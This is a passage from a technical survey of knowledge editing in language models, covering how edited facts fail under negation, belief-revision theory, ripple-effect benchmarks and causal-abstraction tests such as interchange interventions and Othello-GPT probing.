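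These scores are lower than the share of statements that the model calls true after the edit, because Liu and colleagues leave out every statement that it called true both before and after. Suppose the model calls 20 of 100 statements true both before and after the edit, calls 30 true only after it, and never calls the other 50 true. After the edit it calls half of the statements true, but its score is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

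An advantage of the rule, though, is that every success is a change from "false" to "true". That makes 64.6% a fairly large effect for an edit that supposedly only associates a name with a word. The result isn't conclusive, because a model might accept a statement simply because its words now go together. Also asking the model about the negated statement, or about the old answer, could test this.

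### Why "not" arrives too late

Part of the explanation for the negation results lies in the order in which a model processes text. Because the key at "Darrieux" depends only on her name and the text before it, the keys in the plain and negated prompts are identical, and so are the values that the edited matrix $W'$ returns for them:

$$k_{\text{is}} = k_{\text{is not}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad W'k_{\text{is}} = W'k_{\text{is not}}$$

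The edit thus adds the same push towards "English" in both prompts, and only later computation can undo it.

*Causal Path Alignment* (2025) argues that the search for the value makes this worse. Any vector that leads to the target scores well, so the search tends to find one that encodes the target directly and bypasses the steps in which the model normally uses the relation. The paper calls this a subject-dominant shortcut.

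However, word order can't fully explain this, because it applies to original facts as well. Geva and colleagues found that a model gathers information about a subject at the last token of the subject's name and extracts the answer later. An unedited model that completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" has therefore also gathered its information about her before it processes "not". If it can handle the negation of an original fact, something in the later layers must be able to suppress that information.

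Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, looked for that mechanism in Gemma 3 12B, mostly with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The effect of "not" travels first to the words that name the relation ("the capital of") and then to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Attention heads there then attend less to "Spain". When the model successfully changed its answer, the share of one head's attention on such tokens fell from 36.3% to 8.6%, but when the model repeated its old answer, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. The amount of attention those tokens received mattered much more than the contents of their vectors.

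This mechanism could in principle suppress an edited fact too, since it reduces how much the model reads from the subject and doesn't require the subject's vector to change. The Darrieux prompt is harder than the Spain question because its relation also comes before "not", so "not" can't act through the relation's words.

### Do unedited models handle "not" any better?

Liu and colleagues report no figures for how the two models completed the negated prompts before editing. This leaves a gap in their argument, because an unedited model may fail the same test. Some of the failures they count may also have been correct answers that the edit left in place, since "English" was a correct way to complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" before the edit.

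Yoon and colleagues come close to making the missing comparison. They built more than 100,000 pairs of plain and negated prompts from six existing benchmarks and measured how often a model that had answered the plain prompt correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. The eight models they tested each averaged between 37% and 71%. The eight included two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%.

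Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the model that Liu and colleagues edited, did worst. On completions like "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" (Chiesa was an Italian footballer), it repeated its original answer 86.5% of the time. MEMIT's 69.4% on Multi-CounterFact is lower than that. The two studies used different prompts and slightly different models, and Yoon and colleagues had a language model judge which answers were the same. Still, their result means that a high failure rate under negation doesn't show, on its own, that an edit was shallower than the model's other knowledge.

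The lenient measure is less favourable to the edits. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer on 648 pairs of plain and negated prompts. One negated prompt was "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Six unedited open models gave the right answer the higher probability in 92% to 97% of plain prompts, but in only 45% to 58% of negated ones. They therefore favoured the wrong answer in about half of the negated prompts, whereas the models edited with MEMIT did so in 91.4% of cases on Multi-CounterFact. The difference could mean that editing itself causes some of the errors, or that facts about named people are harder to negate than general categories.

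Zhou and colleagues also found that "not" did affect the models internally. In at least 95% of pairs, it shifted the relative probabilities in the right direction, but often too little to change their order. They trace the failures to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the subject whether or not the prompt negates them. To block this attention, they let each token in the layers from a certain point onwards attend only to itself and the first token. This raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. That figure is for the best layer they tried, so it probably overstates the benefit, but all six models improved. They also found that the bias goes back to pretraining, so the model has a shortcut from a subject to its associated words before anyone edits it.

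A model's high confidence in edited facts may make them particularly hard to negate. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer despite negation more often when they were more confident of it to begin with. Editing methods search for values that make the target answer as probable as possible, so we would expect frequent repetition even if the model stored the new fact in the same way as its others.

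### Is the shortcut built in?

Liu and colleagues go further and call the problem intrinsic to precise editing. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone adds faint noise to a picture of a panda until an image classifier labels it a gibbon. Both the attacker and the editor look for a small change that produces a chosen output. Editing optimizes only for cases where the model should say "English", not for cases where it shouldn't, so they argue that nothing in the process pushes the model to use the full meaning of the sentence.

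This seems right as a description of the current objective, but an editor of this kind might still do better. ROME's search already has a second term that keeps the model's description of the subject stable, and one could add a third that penalizes "English" after "is not". Whether a single vector can satisfy both demands depends on how well the later layers can suppress it, and the results on Wiki-CounterFact suggest that they sometimes can. The experiments cover only locate-then-edit methods, so they don't show what would happen after training on synthetic documents, which present the same fact in many contexts.

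Adding negated facts to the edits is a simpler idea, but it has had little success. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to write 1,000 negated statements into a model, then tested whether the model could tell accurate text from invented text. The edited model did slightly better on negated passages, but on one dataset it did worse on passages without negation. *Causal Path Alignment* keeps the locate-then-edit approach but constrains the search for the value to stop it from bypassing the relation.

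Another option is to repair the model's handling of "not" and leave the editor alone. Yoon and colleagues take the change that negation already makes to a model's scores for the next word, enlarge it, and train the model to match the result. If $s$ stands for the scores, the training target is

$$s(x) + \beta\,[\,s(x_{\text{neg}}) - s(x)\,], \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 6 points in the plain question and by 2 in the negated one. With $\beta = 2$, the lead becomes $6 + 2(2 - 6) = -2$, so "Paris" leads by 2. The method sets $\beta$ so that the new answer leads by more when the model was more confident in its original answer.

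In Gemma 3 12B, this raised the share of answers that changed under negation from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks. Average scores on general tests hardly changed. Yoon and colleagues tested it on facts the model already had. If it also worked on edited facts, that would be evidence against the claim that the shortcut comes from the edit.

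*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) still lists superficial editing among the field's unsolved challenges, along with the practice of attaching every edit to its subject.

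## What else should change when one fact changes, and does it?

An edit could pass every negation test and still leave a model inconsistent, because changing one fact can require changing others. If Danielle Darrieux grew up speaking English, her childhood home was probably not an ordinary French one. The model should also answer "English" when asked for the mother tongue of the star of *The Earrings of Madame de…*, even though that question doesn't mention her name. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. Judging whether a model gets them right requires a standard for which beliefs should change, and philosophers were looking for one decades before anyone edited a language model.

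### Two standards for revising beliefs

The best-known logical theory, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that includes everything those sentences logically imply. A new sentence $p$ that fits with $K$ simply joins it. If $p$ contradicts $K$, revision takes two steps:

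$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The first step, $\div\,\neg p$, removes enough beliefs from $K$ that it no longer implies that $p$ is false. The second adds $p$ and whatever now follows from it. The aim is to restore consistency while removing as little as possible, so the beliefs that explain and inform least go first.

Suppose someone believes that Darrieux grew up in France and that everyone who grows up in France has French as their only mother tongue. If they then learn that her mother tongue was English, they have to give up at least one of these beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. The general rule supports conclusions about millions of people, which is a reason to keep it and drop the belief about her childhood. Most people would instead soften the rule to "nearly everyone" and become less sure of both beliefs. AGM can't express this, because in AGM a person either believes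 a sentence or doesn't. Hase and colleagues, whose 2024 critique treats editing as belief revision, add that no single theory of which beliefs to give up is generally accepted.

The Bayesian standard gives every belief a probability. When evidence $E$ arrives, the new probability of a hypothesis $H$ is its old probability given $E$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

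A belief loses probability to the extent that it made the evidence surprising, and no belief has to be given up entirely. Hase and colleagues use this way of revising beliefs as their gold standard. The usual argument for it is that an agent who reasons this way can systematically do better than others in prediction games such as betting.

### Learning a fact and making it true

Even a perfect Bayesian needs to know how a new fact came about. Suppose that 2% of people went to architecture school, that 80% of those who went are architects, and that 1% of everyone else are architects too. The overall share of architects is then $0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.01 = 0.0258$. If we learn that a particular person is an architect, the probability that they went to architecture school becomes

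$$P(\text{school} \mid \text{architect}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.0258} \approx 0.62$$

Now suppose that a government picks someone at random and appoints them as an architect. The appointment says nothing about their education, so the probability that they went to architecture school stays at 0.02. In both cases the new fact is "this person is an architect", but what else we should believe is very different:

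| What happens | Probability of school | Probability of architect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| We learn that the person is an architect | 0.62 | 1 |
| Someone makes the person an architect | 0.02 | 1 |
| We learn that the person went to the school | 1 | 0.8 |
| Someone sends the person to the school | 1 | 0.8 |

Learning a fact changes our beliefs about its causes and effects, whereas intervening to make it true changes only its effects. The last two rows match because nothing else in the example influences both education and occupation. If a love of buildings led people both to the school and to architecture, a random person sent to the school would be less likely to become an architect than someone who chose to go.

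An edit that supplies only the sentence "she is an architect" doesn't specify whether it corrects a belief, introduces a supposition, or records a change in the world. If we learn that Darrieux's mother tongue was English, we should doubt what we believed about her childhood. If we only suppose it was English, we might keep her childhood as it was and ask how her career would have gone. If the world itself has changed, as when a country elects a new president, the name of last year's president stays the same.

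Family relations have the same problem. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) consider an edit that makes A the sibling of B, with the rule that siblings share a father. Changing A's father to B's would satisfy the rule, and fits if B's father adopted A. Changing B's father to A's would also satisfy it, but at most one of these changes can be right.

A well-known benchmark contains an ambiguity of this kind. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) give an example where the musician Prince gains a new sibling, and they expect his mother to stay the same. But one of their rules for generating test questions assigns a person the same mother as a new sibling, which would give Prince a different mother. Synthetic documents can settle such questions, and researchers test models trained on these documents for causal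 implications.

### Objections to the standard

Hase and colleagues list 12 open problems with model editing, several of which concern what a correct revision would be. One is that a single fact can be compatible with many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both might be Canadian, or both might be from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it isn't clear which of these worlds is most similar. A benchmark would need a correct probability for "American" after "Obama's nationality is", and nobody knows what that probability should be. Many edits that only deny something have the same problem. If the edit is that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address remains unknown.

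The conclusions a model should draw from a new fact also depend on what it already believes. Suppose you have seen every object in the world except one, and all the ravens were black. Learning that the last object is a green apple then proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects were still unseen, the same discovery would be almost no evidence about ravens. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and a model's surprising answer after an edit may be reasonable given an unusual background belief. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing work that had checked for this.

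Edits also arrive without context. A typical record pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and gives no source, evidence or conversation. A person would want to know who said so before believing it. Developers may want a model to accept any edit from them but resist false claims from users, and the usual tests don't distinguish developers' edits from users' claims. If developers want to be able to change any belief, they should also test extreme cases, such as the moon being made of cheese. The consequences of these edits are the hardest to work out. For example, it's unclear whether the model should conclude that the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

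Even ordinary consequences are hard to label. If biologists discover a new species and establish that it is a vertebrate, most annotators won't know how likely it is to be venomous, experts may disagree, and people are poor at giving precise probabilities. If half the annotators answer 0.1 and half answer 0.9, the average of 0.5 matches nobody's view. Some existing labels are doubtful for simpler reasons. The zsRE dataset marks "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false, and CounterFact treats "actor" as the only answer to what Tom Hanks does, although a Google search listed 13 professions.

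A model may not have a single set of beliefs to revise. If it simulates the many people whose writing it learned from, an edit may change what it says when it imitates some of them but not others. If it is more like a database, the people who maintain it are responsible for keeping it consistent. So when an edit doesn't carry over to related facts, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited coherence, or its imitation of its sources. A model can also express 80% confidence in two ways. It can give an answer a probability of 0.8, or it can give a probability near 1 to the statement that it is 80% sure. An edit that changes the first may leave the second unchanged.

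These objections limit which tests are fair, but some failures are errors under any view of belief revision, such as when a model's answers imply that A is B's sibling but B is not A's.

### A small world with known answers

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by inventing a world and setting its rules, which also helps them check a network's internal structure. Hase and colleagues took people and other entities from Wikidata and defined five dependencies between their properties. For example, where people studied affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their likely citizenship. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from these rules, with some noise, and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on them from scratch. The model memorized more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

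They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, to calculate what a rational reader should believe. For a basic fact, such as where someone studied, it counts how often each answer $o$ appears for that person:

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}$$

Suppose there are five possible schools, and the text places someone at school A eight times and at school B twice. School A has a probability of $9/15 = 0.6$, and school C, which the text never mentions for this person, has $1/15$. An edit to school C counts as many new mentions of C at once. With 265 new mentions, C's probability is $266/280 = 0.95$. Hase and colleagues gave each edit a weight of either 1,000 mentions or the smallest number that brought the new answer's probability to 0.95. Other benchmarks treat the new fact as certain.

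To predict a person's occupation, the Bayesian model averages over the schools they might have attended. If 70% of people from school C are politicians, compared with 10% of people from the other schools, the edit should raise the probability that this person is a politician from 0.14 to 0.67.

They then edited the transformer by finetuning it with a rank-one adapter and tested it on 5,000 cases. In one, the edit moved the writer Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University, which in this world should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but didn't change the occupation. For edits that should have changed such a dependent fact, the model's answers matched the Bayesian model's this often:

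| Question about | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact, same person | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation, someone else | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation, someone else | 98% | 98% |

The edit had almost none of the consequences it should have had, although it would look excellent on the three measures that most papers report, because it worked and barely changed what the model said about other people. The average error in the model's probabilities for the dependent facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. The model also became no more likely to call the new sentence true, even though it now completed that sentence correctly.

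Some of the incoherence existed before the edit. The probabilities the model gave to a sentence and its negation were off by 0.22 on average before editing and 0.23 afterwards. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the model was small, never learned what words like "not" mean, and might do worse than a larger one.

The Bayesian model is also simpler than a real reader. It estimates where people studied using only sentences about their education, so it would never infer from someone's job as an architect that they went to architecture school. The test therefore covers only the effects of a changed fact, and for effects, learning a fact and intervening to change it usually lead to the same conclusions. The model also gives no special weight to sentences that state a person's occupation directly. That is reasonable in the invented world, where education determines how often each occupation appears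 after someone's name. But a real reader who had often read that Coates was a producer would have good reason to keep believing it after learning that she studied somewhere else.

### The first tests of ripple effects

*MQuAKE*, one of two 2023 benchmarks that tested ripple effects in models trained on ordinary text, asks multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine two to four facts. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should give a new answer when asked who is married to the British prime minister. Models edited with the methods of the time could usually recall the edited facts but often failed these questions. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance falls as the number of steps grows. Zhong, Lu and colleagues criticize the benchmark in *MQuAKE-Remastered* and argue that multi-hop editing can advance only with more reliable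 evaluation.

The other benchmark, RippleEdits, is the one by Cohen and colleagues. It has 4,000 edits. Half are real facts that had recently entered Wikidata, and the rest are invented changes, 1,000 of them to randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 to popular ones. Six criteria cover both the changes that an edit should cause and those it shouldn't. For the edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, they are:

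| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
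| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, so the scores aren't low just because an edit failed or the model lacked a supporting fact. ROME, MEMIT and MEND still averaged between 38% and 66% across the criteria, depending on the model and the type of edit. Scores for subject aliasing, which is close to a rephrasing test, never fell below 86.8%. Scores for logical generalization varied much more. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a model knows more related facts about a famous person, so more of them have to change. ROME did better on larger models, up to the largest tested, with 20 billion parameters.

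Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures by type for each of three models edited with ROME. LLaMA 7B kept its old answer in 20.5% of its failures, gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%, and wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery" in 45%. The benchmark counts these last replies as failures, but they may be the most reasonable ones when an edit has several possible consequences.

### Adding the consequences by hand

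If editing one fact in a model doesn't update the facts that follow from it, a program can derive those facts and edit them in too. ChainEdit does this with rules such as "a person's mother is the spouse of their father". To find rules, Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for pairs of people or things connected both by a direct relation and by a frequent chain of other relations, which gave 3,120 candidates. They then had the language model rate how true each one was, and kept those rated "True" or "Usually True".

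Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice (the names are from the paper's example). The rule about mothers applies, so the program queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the model outputs "Mary", the program adds "Alice's mother is Mary" to the batch and makes both edits together.

On the popular part of RippleEdits, this raised MEMIT's score for logical generalization on Llama 3 8B from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate on the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because the added facts often concern the same subject and so have nearly the same key. A variant of MEMIT designed for that problem kept the success rate at 98.2% and reached 61.5% on logical generalization. Finetuning with LoRA gained about as much, from 23.7% to 65.7%.

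The program draws the conclusions and the editor stores them as separate facts, so the model itself has not become better at inference. On questions that combine the edited fact with others, where the program had usually stored no answer, MEMIT's score rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. The rules also came from a search over the benchmark's relations, so they suit its questions well. When a rule is only usually true, the edit still treats its conclusion as certain. A father's spouse may be a stepmother, so a Bayesian would give Mary a probability below 1. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the rule set expands.

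They also tested whether the model failed because its background knowledge differed from the benchmark's. A test question might assume that a university is in one city when the model places it in another, and the model would then fail however well it reasoned. They therefore made a version of the benchmark that keeps only questions the model's own knowledge can answer. Without the added rules, the MEMIT variant scored 19.5% on this version and 19.3% on the original, so mismatched background knowledge does not explain the failures. Stating the missing facts in the prompt raised the logical generalization score only to 33.1%, but the score on questions that combine facts rose from 33.2% to 68.4%.

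### Putting the new fact in the prompt

Models handle the consequences of a new fact much better when the fact is in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2023 by starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the edited fact. LLaMA 7B scored 29 points higher with this method than with ROME, averaged over the three types of edit. "Imagine that" also presents the fact as a supposition, which a change to the weights can't do.

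He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, extended their earlier comparison of retrieval and weight editing to such questions. They let models answer freely and made the edits one after another. Their measure of related knowledge, portability, covers other names for the subject, reasoning from the new fact, and reversed relations. For Llama 3.1 8B on zsRE they report:

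| Method | Edited questions | Related questions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 8.6% |
| Retrieval from a store of updates | 84.4% | 46.4% |
| New fact in the prompt | 74.8% | 53.8% |
| New fact and worked examples in the prompt | 95.9% | 52.4% |

ROME's zeros reflect the damage from a long series of edits rather than a specific problem with ripple effects. AlphaEdit's result is more informative, because the model usually gave the new answer but could hardly use it for anything else. The last two methods have an advantage because the tester always supplies the right fact. The retrieval system has to find the fact itself, which lowers its score on related questions by only a few points.

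Prompts can also spread an edit too far. The worked examples about facts that should stay the same work against those that teach the new fact. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to choose examples that serve both aims. With it, Llama 3.2 3B still answered correctly on 63.4% of neighbouring facts, up from 41.0% with the best earlier method of this type. The remaining errors occurred even though the model's weights had not changed. The tests cover rephrasings and neighbouring facts but don't cover the consequences of an edit.

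He and colleagues tested single zsRE edits on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers and so could work out an edit's consequences step by step. Its accuracy on related questions was still only 18.0% after ROME and 8.9% after AlphaEdit, compared with 56.5% when the fact was in the prompt. The written reasoning sometimes undid an edit. After one that made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth, the model began with "Dagobert", wrote "Wait, no", and finally answered Clovis I.

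He and colleagues class this as a failure, and for the purpose of editing it is. But under both standards of belief revision, it would often be better to reject an isolated claim that comes with no evidence and conflicts with everything else one knows, so reconsidering an implausible edit may be roughly what a careful reader would do. In this case the model didn't recover the truth either, since Oedipus is the father in the myth. Dagobert and Clovis were both Frankish kings, so the edit seems to have pulled the model towards related names without producing a coherent account.

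### Why edits spread to the wrong places

One proposed explanation is that an edit spreads to whatever the network stores in similar weights, whether or not it follows logically. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured this with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability shows how each weight would have to change to make that answer more likely. They took the cosine of the angle between the gradients for two facts $x$ and $y$, each with a question $q$ and an original answer $a$:

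$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

The similarity between two facts' gradients should affect whether editing one changes the other, because a small step $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the probability of an answer by about $\nabla_\theta P \cdot \Delta\theta$. Suppose that the gradients for "United States" as Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship and "English" as his language both have length one, and that a step directly against the first lowers the probability of "United States" by 0.10. If the similarity between the gradients is 0.8, the same step lowers the probability of "English" by about 0.08. If it is 0.1, the drop is only about 0.01, so the model keeps the old language when the citizenship changes.

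Across edits with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 and Llama 2, gradient similarity correlated with how well the related answer changed, with correlations as high as 0.85. It could also explain why models often answered "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks, after an edit that made him a Syrian citizen. The gradient for "Syria" as an answer to the language question was much more similar to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Similarity was close to zero between English and Chinese versions of a fact, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

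Negation showed the opposite pattern. The gradients for a fact and its negation were very similar, and the edit spread to the negated question when it should not have. Qin and colleagues attribute all three kinds of failure to low similarity in their abstract, but their own results on negation contradict this. High similarity predicts that an edit will spread, whether or not it should. They also note that they found a correlation and have not shown causation.

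*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the keys that locate-then-edit methods use. Related facts updated best when their keys were moderately close to the edited fact's key. Fewer updated correctly when the keys were very close but the facts needed different new answers, much as two edits about one subject interfere with each other. Where many facts that should have stayed the same were close together, more of them changed, without a comparable increase in wanted changes. These results are also correlational.

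A different explanation concerns the order of the layers. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", a model first has to identify the Burj Khalifa and then find its country. It tends to do the first step in earlier layers than the second. If an edit stores the building's new location in an early layer, the model may not have identified the building by the time it passes that layer. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this with ROME on GPT-J, editing either the first or the second fact in each chain:

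| Layers edited | Two-step accuracy, first fact edited | Two-step accuracy, second fact edited | Specificity on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

On two-step questions, early edits worked better for the first fact and late edits for the second, as the explanation predicts. The result for the first fact is ambiguous, because late edits also failed more often on simple rephrasings. But late edits did better for the second fact despite this weakness.

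Copying the edit into six layers roughly doubled average accuracy, from 16.1% to 31.6%, but all of the gain came from questions where the second fact was edited. The answer to these two-step questions is the edit target, so if the edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, a model that outputs "Spain" for almost any building will be right without following the chain. Specificity was 17.0%, which means the model preferred the edit target for most neighbouring subjects, so some of the gain probably comes from this leakage.

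Edits can also make a model's answers inconsistent. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) edited 13 models with up to 123 billion parameters, mainly with AlphaEdit. They edited broad topics, subtopics and specific facts, and found that the edits often changed related facts that should have stayed the same. An edited model might state in one context that Paris is the capital of Germany and in another that it is the capital of France. Their evidence on how far edits spread is weak, because many of the accuracies on four-option questions were close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the paper makes conflicting claims about whether edits to broad topics or to specific facts spread more.

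Hase and colleagues suggest that the cause may be more basic than layers or gradients, because training never requires a model to take in a new fact and adjust the rest of what it has learned. The model learns to predict a fixed body of text, and later training rewards truthful answers according to a fixed set of human judgments. There is therefore no obvious reason why a few more steps of optimization on one sentence about Beyoncé's latest album should make the model rationally revise everything it knows about her. They do mention one sign that models could develop this ability. During finetuning, models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved useful for predicting later data, which is a small part of what a rational reader does with new evidence.

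## Does an edited representation do the causal work attributed to it?

Tests of an edit's consequences look only at a model's answers, so they can't show whether the edited activations are the ones the model relies on for the property in question. A linear probe can't show this either, because the model may not use the information the probe reads. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a clear case in a one-layer transformer trained on the board game Othello. A probe could read the board state from the model's activations with roughly 90% accuracy, but changing the encoded board did not change the model's moves accordingly.

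*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in the task, and it must be possible for the information to be wrong. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher can change the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the property and check whether the output changes as predicted. A causal model can supply the prediction.

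### Swapping one value

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each that calculates its value, usually from other variables. For adding three numbers, one such model is

$$S = a + b, \qquad Y = S + c$$

An intervention on this model overrides a variable's rule and sets the variable directly. An interchange intervention sets it to the value it would have had for a different input. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 7), which sums to 16. Taking $S = 4 + 5 = 9$ from the source and keeping $c = 3$ from the base gives $9 + 3 = 12$.

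The researcher then makes the same swap in a network that adds. They run the network on the source, save the activation that supposedly encodes $S$, and insert it while running the network on the base. An output of 12 supports the causal model. An output of 6 means the swap made no difference, and 16 means the activation also carried $c$. Causal tracing also moves activations between runs, but it only checks whether doing so restores the original answer. Here the predicted answer is not the correct sum for either input, so the network is less likely to produce it by accident.

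Two networks can pass every ordinary addition test and still differ under this one:

| Hidden units | How the network computes its output | Output after swapping the unit for $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ and $c$ | Adds both | 12 |
| $a+b$, $a$ and $b+c$ | Adds the last two | 6 |

A probe would read $a+b$ perfectly from both networks, but only the one in the first row uses it.

Real networks rarely give a variable its own unit. Suppose that the two hidden units are $u = 2S + c$ and $v = S + 2c$, and that the output is $(u+v)/3$. Swapping $u$ alone gives about 11.3, which matches nothing. But $S$ equals $(2u - v)/3$ and $c$ equals $(2v - u)/3$, so one can calculate both, replace $S$ by 9, and convert back. The units become 21 and 15, and the output is 12. In general, if $A$ is the change of coordinates and $D$ selects the coordinates to swap, the new activation is

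$$\hat{h} = A^{-1}\big((I - D)\,A(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,A(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns $A$ by gradient descent. It freezes the network's weights and adjusts $A$ until the swaps produce the outputs the causal model predicts.

If every intervention on the network has the effect that the matching intervention has in the causal model, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues write this as

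$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model, $\tau$ translates the network's state into the causal model's variables, and $\omega$ translates the intervention $i$. One of their examples is a network that sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious causal model checks each pair and then compares the two results. No grouping of individual neurons fitted this model, but it did fit once the researchers had rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer.

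### Editing a board that the researcher can see

Othello is an unusually good test of such edits. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The moves so far therefore determine the board, and the board and the player to move determine which moves are legal.

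Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the model never saw a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without the games that began with it. That model's error rate on ordinary test games was 0.02%.

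They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer of the network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

To change the encoded board to a new one, $B'$, they used gradient descent on the activation $x$ itself:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

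Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when $p(x)$ matches $B'$. Each edit changed one square. The researchers edited the activations for the latest move at layer 4 and repeated the edit at every later layer, because the next layer otherwise partly restored the old board.

They compared the model's $N$ most probable moves with the $N$ legal moves on the new board. Each mistake counts twice, once for the illegal move included and once for the legal move left out. The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for the model's unedited predictions. In a harder test, they edited in boards that no legal game can produce, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The model had never trained on a game that led to such a board, so it can't have memorized the right moves.

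*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a nonlinear probe might itself calculate the board from a record of the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the probe's labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so they labelled squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, up from only 75% when squares were labelled by colour.

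High accuracy alone could be misleading, since much of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the linear probe with a baseline that ignores the capture rule and assumes no disc ever changes colour. The probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline's accuracy and a perfect score.

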